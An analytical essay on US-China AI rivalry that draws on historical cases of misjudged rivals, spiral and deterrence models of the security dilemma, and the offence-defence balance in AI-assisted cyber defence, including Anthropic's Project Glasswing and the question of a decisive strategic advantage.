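Similar beliefs about rivals have been badly wrong before. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs. The letter, which the physicist Leo Szilard had largely written, added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists.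 Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project believing they might already be behind Germany.

By early 1942 the German army had decided that an atomic bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. German physicists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. British intelligence had concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large programme, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, wanted firmer proof. An Allied mission called Alsos found that proof in November 1944, among a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg.

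The Allies were right about Nazi Germany's hostility but overestimated its progress toward an atomic bomb. Starting their own bomb project was still sensible given what they knew in 1939, since a Nazi bomb would have been catastrophic. It is more troubling that the project continued after the error came to light. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because there was no German bomb to fear, but almost everyone else stayed. By then the project was hard to stop and had other purposes. Proof that China was not racing to AGI might likewise do little to change American plans.

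### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the Sputnik satellite. American intelligence soon forecast that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. As late as June 1961, the main American estimate was 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. That September, with better photographs from the first spy satellites, analysts cut the figure to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union probably had about four in service, while the United States had several dozen.

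The early forecasts went wrong partly because analysts had little direct evidence. They estimated what Soviet factories could produce if Moscow wanted a large missile force as soon as possible, so their numbers depended on a guess about Soviet intentions. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that the Soviet Union was turning out missiles like sausages. He had actually chosen to build only a few of the clumsy first model and wait for a better one.

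Americans therefore overestimated Soviet progress and, in at least one respect, Soviet hostility. Many feared that Moscow was rushing to build a force that could disarm the United States in a surprise attack. Khrushchev did repeatedly threaten West Berlin in those years, but he was not rushing to build such a force.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian argues that Americans now make comparable mistakes about Chinese AI, treating ambitions as achievements and resources as useful capabilities. Many Americans think China has a decisive advantage because it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity, and electricity cannot replace missing chips. Americans also point to star researchers who have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019,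 87 still did in 2025. Qian adds that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

Qian's figures are good evidence that China is not about to overtake the United States, but they cannot show what China would do if it took the lead. They also matter less to someone who fears a rival close behind, because a rival that is months behind could still catch up if the leader paused for long enough.

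### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned countries from developing or stockpiling germ weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed and then greatly expanded its germ weapons programme, hiding much of it in Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme.

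In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that explanation plausible. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, twenty years after the treaty opened for signature, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

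Here the error was trusting a rival that was cheating. Anyone who had learned from the German bomb and the missile gap that fears about rivals are usually exaggerated would have been prone to this error. The case also shows that an official civilian purpose, such as Biopreparat had and China's computing grid has now, proves little.

The mistake harmed the United States less than it might have. President Nixon had given up germ weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because a country with nuclear weapons seemed to have little need of them. In trust dilemma terms, the United States could bear to hold back while its rival cheated. Someone who expects AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage would say that the United States could not risk making the same mistake with China.

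### Mirror imaging

All three cases involve some mirror imaging, or assuming that a rival thinks the way you do. Allied physicists knew how they would use fission in Germany's position and expected the Germans to do the same. American analysts who thought intercontinental missiles were the obvious priority assumed that Khrushchev agreed.

Assuming that a rival thinks as you do can produce misplaced trust as easily as misplaced suspicion. Americans who considered germ weapons almost useless had some reason to expect that Soviet planners would gladly give them up too. Soviet officials made the reverse mistake, and they cheated partly because they believed the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were secretly running a programme like his own, and changed his mind only after touring American sites in 1991.

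Transformer accuses American policymakers of mirror imaging, or projecting their own fears and dreams of AGI onto China. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar, told the publication that AGI is a "heroic narrative" in the United States and that most Chinese discussion is less messianic. Chinese planners have instead compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

That correction is useful but can go too far, because rivals sometimes do think alike, especially when one has been reading the other's research papers. Zhipu's plans for AI that improves itself would sound familiar in San Francisco, as would Qiushi's warning about an intelligence explosion. It is safer to ask what a particular official or company would gain from AGI and what they would have to give up to get it.

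### The cases people remember

These three historical cases cannot show how often beliefs about rivals are wrong, or in which direction they usually err, because famous cases are a biased sample. People remember the missile gap because the error was large and embarrassing, but they rarely remember estimates that turned out to be about right.

Cases that support other conclusions are easy to find. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month. The CIA had underestimated a rival's progress, which did not happen in any of the three better-known cases. Some inferences have also been right. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

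The differences between AI and nuclear weapons also complicate the comparison. Satellites could count missile launchers, and a bomb programme needed uranium and enormous factories. Hatz lists critics' objections to the comparison, including that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies build much of it, and that experts disagree about the risks. She answers that the comparison can be useful even if the two are not closely similar. It provides concepts for describing a rivalry and can help identify policies that are likely to fail, though she does not claim that it can provide probabilities.

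Another bias in the historical record probably makes misplaced trust look rarer than it is. The Allies stopped fearing a German atomic bomb when they captured the German programme's papers, and American belief in a missile gap ended when satellites photographed Soviet launch sites. But a hidden programme usually comes to light only through a defector or an accident, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did, and a rival that cheated without ever being caught would not appear in the record.

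## Do a rival's apparent intentions depend on one's own conduct?

A government trying to judge a rival's intentions is usually also taking actions that affect that rival. If Washington cuts off China's chip supply and Beijing then hides its AI research, American officials could see the secrecy as a sign of ambition or as a reaction to the cutoff. Jervis's 1976 book on misperception set out two theories of such behaviour, the spiral model and the deterrence model, which imply opposite policies.

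### Two theories of pressure

In the spiral model, a rival arms because it feels threatened. A threat therefore makes it arm faster, and the government that made the threat then sees the hostility it had expected. A concession makes the rival feel safer, so it can slow its buildup.

In the deterrence model, the rival is hostile however others treat it, and only the prospect of punishment holds it back. Concessions make matters worse because, according to a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, the rival concludes that it frightened the other side into giving way, and so makes new demands backed by new threats. If the other side then stands firm, the rival may doubt its resolve, go too far and start a war.

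| One's own move | Fearful rival (spiral model) | Hostile rival (deterrence model) |
|---|---|---|
| A concession | Feels safer and eases off | Sees weakness and demands more |
| A threat | Feels less safe and arms faster | Holds back, if it believes the threat |

The First World War is the usual example of a spiral. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, cite Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, who thought that each side had mistaken the other's arms purchases for hostile acts. But the political scientist Andrew Kydd notes in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) that many historians see aggressive motives in the continental powers of the time. British policy towards Hitler is the usual example for the deterrence model. The Soviet germ weapons programme, which grew after the United States gave up its own, seems to fit that model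 too.

The recommended policy depends on whether a rival is greedy or insecure. Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor* that the standard policy toward a greedy state is deterrence, while an insecure state poses a security dilemma, which has no such simple solution. A rival can also be both greedy and insecure. Kydd's model includes such states, and the Chinese Communist Party could fear American AI while also hoping to dominate its neighbours. Pressure on such a rival might deter it in some ways and provoke it in others.

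### What a secret programme reveals

Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival is hostile. It restricts the rival's supply of chips, and the rival starts a secret AI programme. A hostile rival would do this 90 per cent of the time, and a fearful one, alarmed by the loss of its chips, would do it 60 per cent of the time.

Out of 100 such rivals, 40 would be hostile and 60 fearful, and 36 in each group would start a secret programme. Half of the rivals with a programme would therefore be hostile, so seeing one should raise the government's estimate of hostility from 40 to 50 per cent.

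An official who has forgotten about the chip restriction would see no reason for a fearful rival to start a secret programme, and might put the chance at only 10 per cent. Just 6 of the 60 fearful rivals would then start one, so the estimated chance that the rival is hostile would jump to 86 per cent (36 out of 42). The two estimates use the same starting belief and the same intelligence report, and differ only because this official forgot their own side's restriction.

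The gap widens if the quarrel continues. If the government tightens its restrictions and the rival makes a second, equally telling move, the careful estimate rises to 60 per cent and the forgetful one to 98 per cent.

Officials can also excuse a rival too readily. An official who thinks a fearful rival would start a programme just as often as a hostile one would learn nothing from the programme and keep the estimate at 40 per cent. If the rival had started the programme before the restriction, the restriction could not explain it, so the higher estimate would be nearer the truth. Much of the argument about China is over which of its actions came before the restrictions on it.

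Pressure also makes a rival's intentions harder to judge. The more frightening a restriction is, the more likely even a rival acting out of fear is to respond with a secret programme, so finding one tells observers less about what the rival intends.

### Suspicion between rational states

Even the careful government in this example became more suspicious. Jervis put much of the blame for spirals on psychological errors, but Kydd's 1997 paper showed that rational states can also become more afraid of each other as they arm.

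In Kydd's model, a state does not know whether its rival is greedy, or how much its rival fears it. A state that wants only security and trusts its rival can refrain from building weapons, but a frightened or greedy state may build them. A build-up therefore rules out the possibility that the rival is both peaceful and trusting, which makes greed more likely.

The same reasoning applies to the rival. Suppose its officials also start with a 40 per cent estimate that the other government is hostile, and think a hostile government would restrict their access to chips 90 per cent of the time and a fearful one 60 per cent. After seeing restrictions, they should also raise their estimate to 50 per cent. Both governments could be afraid rather than hostile, and reason correctly, and still trust each other less than before.

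Kydd also found that a state can show its peaceful intentions by not building weapons, and that weak states and those that would be badly hurt by arms races and war are especially likely to do so. By that reasoning, the United States and China are less likely to show restraint this way, since neither is weak.

In a 2005 book, Kydd went on to argue that tragic spirals, in which two states that want only security end up in conflict, are probably a small share of all conflicts. As states learn more about each other, peaceful ones should mistake each other for aggressors less often. If Kydd is right, serious conflict between two countries usually means that at least one of them wants more than security, though it does not show which.

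### How one misread act can start a cycle

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky doubt that tragic conflicts are so rare. Their paper *Cycles of Conflict* (2014) models two groups that take turns to act over many generations. Each group is either hostile and always attacks, or is willing to be peaceful if it expects peace in return. A peaceful act sometimes looks like an attack, perhaps because extremists within the group act on their own. Each generation of leaders sees only the other side's latest act and does not know how the conflict began.

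The trust dilemma values from the start of this discussion illustrate the model: mutual restraint is worth 4, mutual conflict 2, and being peaceful towards an attacker 0. Suppose that 5 per cent of peaceful acts look like attacks. A peaceful act then brings 4 if the other side is willing to be peaceful and reads it correctly, and 0 otherwise. An attack brings 2, because the other side responds in kind. Being peaceful is therefore the better choice if the chance that the other side is hostile is below about 47 per cent.

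Leaders who start with an estimate of 20 per cent begin peacefully. But because misreadings are rare, leaders who see an apparent attack in the first period should raise their estimate to 83 per cent, and they fight back. The other side sees a real attack and responds with its own.

Later leaders also see attacks, but an attack means less to them, because there has been more time for some forgotten mistake to start the fighting. In period *t*, the estimate after an apparent attack is

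*h* / [*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − (1 − *m*)ᵗ)]

where *h* is the starting estimate of hostility and *m* is the share of peaceful acts that look like attacks. In this example it falls to 49 per cent by the sixth period and 45 per cent by the seventh, when leaders decide to risk a peaceful act. If the other side is not hostile, peace returns until the next misreading. The two economists see this pattern in conflicts that once looked endless, such as the one in Northern Ireland, which led to a ceasefire in 1994 and a peace agreement in 1998.

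Making misreadings rarer does not solve the problem, because leaders then have more reason to believe that an apparent attack is real. If only 1 per cent of peaceful acts looked like attacks, leaders in the example would wait until the thirtieth period before trying peace again. Conflicts would start less often but last longer, so the share of time spent fighting would not fall to zero. Acemoglu and Wolitzky disagree with Kydd in their later work because they model a continuing relationship, while his result comes from a game the two sides play only once.

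They also found that two peaceful sides eventually learn to trust each other if both know that one of them has misread an act, but can become stuck in permanent conflict if only the side that misread it knows what it saw. In 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The finding suggests that each government could also use it to find out how the other had interpreted an act.

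The model works only if leaders have short memories. A group that knew it had started the fighting would realise that the other side's attacks were no evidence about its character, and would become peaceful again. American and Chinese officials can look up the date of every chip restriction, but they still disagree about who started the quarrel. In the model, leaders who are more confident that the other side started the fighting are more likely to fight.

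The AI race may also leave less time for a conflict to end on its own. In the model, there is always another period in which to try again, but a leader who expects a decisive strategic advantage within a few years would not assume this.

### Judging one's own side more kindly

*Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a monograph from the US Army War College, reviews evidence on whether people in practice discount their own provocations, as the forgetful official does. One early observer, the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, spoke Russian and visited the Soviet Union. In 1961 he wrote that the Russians' distorted picture of Americans was curiously similar to the Americans' picture of them.

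In the best test involving the United States and China, Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments on the American and Chinese publics in 2016 and published the results in 2024. Respondents considered two conflict scenarios, one in the South China Sea and the other in Hawaii.

Chinese and American respondents both attributed their own country's actions to defensive motives and the other country's to offensive ones. These answers contradict each other, so at least one public was wrong. Chinese respondents judged American intentions far more negatively than Americans judged Chinese intentions.

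The researchers also asked some people to think first about how the other side saw things, which many scholars have recommended as a remedy for spirals. This made Americans more willing to reciprocate de-escalation, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate. Abbe explains that the Chinese respondents saw de-escalation as a sign of weakness.

The Chinese result makes the two theories harder to tell apart. The Chinese respondents considered their own country defensive, but they reacted to a concession the way the deterrence model predicts a hostile rival would. So a government that makes a concession and gets a harsh response cannot be sure that its rival was hostile all along.

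The respondents were members of the public answering questions about imaginary crises, and leaders might behave differently. But in a separate study, Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary people, and found that political scientists overstate the differences between the two groups. A bigger problem is that the surveys took place six years before Washington imposed broad chip controls, and American opinion has hardened since. The share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42 per cent in 2024, and Abbe suspects that Americans might now answer more as the Chinese respondents did.

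In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) surveyed both publics in early 2020 and mid-2023, before and after the October 2022 controls. They reminded people of things that scholars expect to calm fear of the other country, including trade ties, nuclear weapons and the way each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these reminders easily reduced the sense of threat.

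People's existing beliefs about the other country seem to explain the pattern better than culture does. Abbe reports that Americans tend to explain what others do by their character, while East Asians consider a wider range of causes. That should have made Chinese respondents quicker to see American moves as responses to circumstances, but they judged the other country more harshly than American respondents did.

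### Why seeing the other side's view can fail

One reason is that people misjudge the other side's view. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024), a study with 839 participants, asked some Americans why they felt threatened by climate change or illegal immigration, and asked others to guess their reasons. People who agreed that the issue was dangerous guessed fairly well. People who didn't agree guessed no better than chance, even though they seemed to be trying. An American official who cannot imagine the United States as dangerous may likewise fail to understand what frightens Beijing.

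The effect of considering a rival's perspective also depends on the relationship. In one experiment that Abbe describes, students in China's Zhejiang province divided money with a partner. Thinking about the partner's perspective made them send the partner more when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive. In a Canadian study that simulated an arms race, however, pairs reached more peaceful outcomes when both people considered the other's perspective. But they were negotiating face to face, which survey respondents cannot do and officials do only occasionally.

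Committees may not correct these errors. In three large experiments, Kertzer and other colleagues found groups just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish choices, including seeing harmful acts as intentional. In another experiment, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve and changed their minds less when they received new information. An American security council or a Chinese Politburo could therefore hold on to a first impression longer than any of its members would alone.

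Time pressure may also affect which model people find convincing. Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that the deterrence model appeals to intuition, while people who think carefully tend to favour diplomacy. Their evidence includes an experiment that put people under time pressure and an analysis of Cold War texts by American foreign policy leaders. This suggests that officials who believe they are in a race will find the deterrence model more convincing than they otherwise would, though an intuitive model can still be right.

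Being ahead of a rival may not make a government less afraid of it. In *The Damocles Delusion*, Pomeroy reports experiments in the United States and China in which feeling that one's country was powerful made other countries seem more threatening. Anthropic wants an American lead of one to two years over China and expects it to help safety talks. If Pomeroy is right, a longer lead could also make American officials more afraid of what China is doing.

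### Export controls as a signal

The chip controls are a more convincing signal than a speech because they cost American companies sales. They give Beijing good reason to conclude that Washington will accept economic losses to slow Chinese AI. They are weaker evidence of motive, since the United States might impose them as readily out of fear as out of hostility.

The October 2022 chip controls are not really a deterrent, however. To deter a rival, a government must promise to punish it for doing something and to leave it alone otherwise. The controls set no condition that Beijing could meet to end them, so it would lose the chips whatever it did about military AI or surveillance.

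Many supporters of the controls would not mind this, because they aim to slow China, not to improve its intentions. The controls could succeed at that even if the spiral model were correct. The United States might gain a year but face a more hostile China. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the United States does with the year and how much more dangerous the hostility makes China.

The closest the United States came to a concession was allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. Beijing let DeepSeek buy the chip early in 2026 but kept pressing its AI developers to use domestic hardware. This response doesn't fit either theory neatly, because a fearful rival should have relaxed a little and a hostile one should have bought as many chips as it could. After the 2025 ban on Nvidia's H20, Chinese officials had little reason to rely on permission that a president could withdraw.

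### The opening line of the AI Action Plan

So far, these models have treated each country as a single player with fixed aims. But people within a country disagree, and pressure from abroad can affect which of them prevail. A threat might make a government more hostile by discrediting the officials who had argued for restraint.

The opening line of the US AI Action Plan of July 2025, about global dominance, may have made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules, according to a single second-hand remark. Nobody has identified a safety rule that failed because of the line.

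The line was easy to write, so it is weaker evidence of American intentions than the chip controls are. But it could still have done harm, whether or not Washington meant it.

The same thing can happen in Washington, where suspicion of China has made an argument for safety look disloyal. Transformer reports that in 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for more international cooperation on AI regulation, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". The chief executive of the Meta-funded American Edge Project said lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda effort.

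Chinese advocates of caution did not disappear after the Action Plan. In November 2026 the Party's theoretical journal published a warning about an intelligence explosion, and Beijing agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents. If the line weakened them, the effect was probably temporary or small compared with other influences, such as what newer AI models could do.

### What China wanted before the controls

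People who favour the deterrence model can reasonably reply that the October 2022 controls cannot have caused ambitions that China already had. Its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 dates from 2017, and its wish to make its own chips is older. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, also aimed to replace foreign technology.

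That is a strong argument against blaming the controls for China's goals, but a weaker one against the claim that the controls changed how China pursues those goals. A government that once hoped to lead in AI with American chips might turn to secrecy, smuggling or closer military supervision after losing access to them. It might also care more about winning. An official judging China's conduct since 2022 would be wrong to ignore the provocation of the controls or to excuse everything China has done as a reaction to them.

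Each government can also trace the quarrel back to a date that makes its own actions look like a response. Chinese officials can start with 2018, when the United States banned sales of American parts to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE for a few months, and 2019, when it restricted sales to Huawei. Americans can point to China's industrial plans of 2014 and 2015, and Chinese officials can reply that those plans reflected an older fear of depending on the United States.

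Comparing technologies would help separate these accounts. If the controls changed China's conduct, secrecy and military involvement should have grown faster after October 2022 in the fields that Washington restricted than in similar fields it left alone. Xiao's study of how the Chinese military reacted to AlphaGo used a similar comparison. The test would be imperfect because Washington restricted the technologies it already considered most dangerous, and China might have expanded its work on those anyway.

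Internal Chinese records could show more directly whether officials approved a secret programme because of the controls or had already planned it. Budgets and orders from before October 2022 would be especially useful, because nobody could have written them to justify a response to the controls.

Washington could also test the spiral model with a lasting concession. It could let China buy a fixed quantity of chips for several years, under a law that a president could not easily reverse, and watch whether Beijing became more open about its most advanced AI work. Greater openness would support the model, and continued secrecy would count against it, though not decisively, since Beijing might still be afraid or might see the offer as weakness. The test would harm the United States if China turned out to be hostile.

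The most direct evidence of whether China is hostile or afraid would be how it behaves where it has an advantage and little to fear, since a rival motivated only by fear would not need to exploit the advantage. China's treatment of weaker countries that depend on its technology offers some evidence of this kind, but it has not yet had a lead over the United States in AI that it could choose to exploit or not.

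## Does AI favour the attacker or the defender, and who believes which?

How much developers and officials fear one another depends partly on what they believe about the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a given effort achieves more in attack or in defence. A government that can easily defend itself can survive misjudging a rival's intentions, but the same mistake could be fatal if attacking is easier.

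Nobody has settled whether AI favours attackers or defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the question as open, because both can use a tool that finds weaknesses in software. It cites one study suggesting that attackers already have an advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

### Jervis's four cases

In his 1978 article on the security dilemma, Jervis distinguished four cases, based on whether offence or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones.

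| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Arms look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | A milder security dilemma: both sides may be able to feel safe |
| Arms can be told apart | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and a build-up gives warning | Doubly stable |

In the doubly dangerous case, a state that wants only safety has to buy the same weapons as an aggressor, and may have to strike first to protect what it has. In the doubly stable case, it can buy defensive weapons that don't threaten others, and a state that buys offensive ones reveals that it may be an aggressor. Jervis thought the milder dilemma fitted most of history, since attacking is usually harder than defending but most armies can do both.

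Europe before the First World War came close to the doubly dangerous case, largely because its leaders believed attackers had a big advantage. In fact, machine guns and barbed wire meant attackers would suffer extremely heavy losses. Jervis concluded that if the leaders had understood the technology of the time, they would have been in the doubly stable case.

It is difficult to sort weapons into offensive and defensive, because defensive equipment can help an attacker. Egypt, for example, could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without good anti-aircraft defences. Jervis's article still offers some rough guides. Anything that cannot move, such as a fort, is mostly defensive, and a weapon that depends on surprise is almost always offensive.

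The first guide is not much help with AI, because a data centre cannot move but people can use its models' output anywhere. The guide about surprise is more useful, at least for hacking. A secret software flaw is useful to an attacker only until the software's owner learns of it and fixes it, so a developer that reports the flaws its models find gives up a means of attack. But outsiders see only the reports, so they cannot tell how many flaws a developer has kept secret.

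AI therefore belongs among the arms whose offensive and defensive uses are hard to tell apart. It is doubly dangerous if it favours the attacker, and creates a milder security dilemma if it favours the defender. Which side it favours differs from one use of AI to another and can change over time.

Some researchers doubt that a bigger advantage for the attacker is always worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* uses a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence is much easier than attack, and worst when attack has a moderate advantage. In that worst case, keeping the peace takes expensive armies and any war is large. When attack has a very strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and small. Even a quick war between the United States and China could be catastrophic, however, because both have nuclear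 weapons.

### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when both sides increase their spending at the same pace. If a country builds a wall along its border, attackers will go through any gap, so half a wall gives much less than half the protection of a whole one. When both sides spend more, the attacker benefits at first because it can send more soldiers through the gaps, but the defender benefits once the gaps close.

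Their model of software works in the same way. A program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the number it can expect to use is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 usable ones. If better tools let each side find 50, the number rises to 25. It falls back to 9 when each side finds 90, and to zero when both find everything.

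AI that makes software flaws easier to find has the same effect as both sides spending more on the search. It should help attackers first and defenders later, provided defenders find flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Defenders would do even better if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe think may happen as the tools improve.

This happy ending depends on defenders fixing everything they find. Suppose that both sides find *x* flaws but defenders fix only a share *f* of theirs. The attacker can then expect to use

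*x* × (1 − *f* × *x* / *N*)

If *f* is less than one half, this number always rises as the tools improve. In the example, if both sides find all 100 flaws and defenders fix 30, attackers have 70 left to use.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises a similar problem about organisations that are slow to protect themselves. The model's result matters to them only if they invest in defence. A hospital that never installs an update gains nothing from the discovery of the flaw it fixes, and an attacker can study the update to find the flaw.

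### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a large practical test of these ideas. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and shared it with selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. At the launch, Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It hoped the project would help give defenders a "durable advantage".

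The clearest success was with the Firefox browser. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, using Mythos, fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. They fixed 271 flaws in one version, over ten times as many as they had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

Other software proved harder to repair. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. It had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design fixes.

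Anthropic offered some reassuring explanations for the low number of fixes, including that many reports were recent and that it had probably missed some fixes. But the number remained low. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws in June. Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck found 202 fixes listed in Anthropic's public ledger, and another 2,096 reports to maintainers without a confirmed fix. By then, maintainers had had plenty of time to deal with the earliest reports, though new ones kept arriving.

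Outsiders cannot check much of this. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a fix.

The balance between attackers and defenders seems to depend heavily on who has to fix the flaws. Companies can fix their own code quickly, and customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In open-source projects, confirmed fixes cover far less than half of the reported flaws. By the reasoning above, better ways of finding flaws would for now help attackers there, if they had a model as good as Mythos.

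Mythos can find flaws and also write exploits, which are ways of taking advantage of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, considers it a major advance in writing exploits, and points out that an attacker must both find a flaw and write an exploit for it. Defenders use exploits too, to prove that a flaw is real, but they can often fix a flaw without one.

An increase in known flaws may not increase the danger, because attackers may exploit only some of them. If AI doubled the number of flaws publicly recorded in a year, attackers who kept exploiting the same share would exploit twice as many. But if they could only handle as many as before, the danger would stay about the same.

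Anthropic expects defence to dominate in the long run, according to its launch post, quoted by the blog skybrian. The May progress report warns of new risks in the meantime, while people find flaws faster than they fix them. Garfinkel and Dafoe predicted something similar seven years earlier. But defenders will have the advantage in the long run only if repairs speed up too.

### The same model seen from China

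Anthropic presented Glasswing as a defensive project. After reading Anthropic's safety report on Mythos, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns* reports that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and wanted China to develop an equivalent.

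The fear was reasonable, even though Zhou's company sells protection against hackers and benefits from alarm. Chinese computers run much of the software in which Mythos found flaws, and Anthropic does not serve majority Chinese-owned companies. Chinese users benefit once a fix comes out, but until then they may be exposed to a flaw that Anthropic and its partners already know about.

In May, Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers. It had good reasons to wait, as it was checking the flaws and trying not to overwhelm volunteers. But Chinese officials could not rule out that American intelligence agencies had seen the list, and Anthropic planned to expand Glasswing with the help of the American and allied governments.

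Anthropic had used the same reasoning when it warned about what the Chinese Communist Party could have done with such a model. A Chinese security official might have the same fear about the United States.

If Zhipu was right in August that it had matched Mythos, the defenders' head start lasted only about four months. 360 has revealed its own system, Tulongfeng, according to another OODA Loop article, which argues that the AI arms race favours attackers in cyberspace. Such systems could protect Chinese networks and threaten American ones. Even if Anthropic meant what it said about defence, it may have given China a reason to build them.

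### Drones

Attackers can use swarms of cheap drones to exhaust expensive defences. Larger swarms on both sides could eventually favour defenders if they can close every gap in their defences.

Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that defenders can do this against missiles. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting, about 9 of every 100 missiles get past. If both sides fire ten times as many, about 90 of 1,000 get past. But defensive drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, so a large enough swarm might fill the air around the target it is defending.

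Attackers have learned quickly so far. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) report in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. But they attribute what such groups have learned to human skill rather than AI, so these attacks are little evidence of how AI will change the balance between attacker and defender.

### Could one country gain a decisive strategic advantage?

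The largest dispute about the balance between attacker and defender is whether superintelligence could give one side a decisive strategic advantage. Against a nuclear-armed rival, that side would have to make nuclear retaliation impossible, or at least bearable.

Some people fear that AI could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers so precisely that an attacker could destroy them all, or that it could design a missile defence that nothing gets through. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make this possible. In a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, he predicts that those who have superintelligence will wield "complete dominance over those who don't". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also takes the possibility seriously.

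The political scientist James Fearon thinks that nuclear deterrence would survive. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND, he writes that the threatened country could build decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. The attacker could never test its plan under real conditions, so it would be risking its own cities on a first attempt.

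The attacker would also need to be almost perfect. If its rival had 300 warheads and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, three would get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be only about 5 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of stopping them all, the attacker would need about a 99.98 per cent chance of stopping each one.

This calculation treats each warhead as a separate problem. An attacker that could disable the rival's whole command system at once would have only one problem to solve, though probably a very hard one. The balance between attack and defence in cyber operations therefore matters to the nuclear balance too.

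Other analysts share Fearon's doubts. Coates, whose work Patell and Guest cite, thinks a decisive strategic advantage is unlikely because too many difficult technical conditions would have to hold. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also expect nuclear deterrence to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would be decisive only if it improved military power suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual gains or interfere. Spies might also steal the technology before its owner could exploit the lead.

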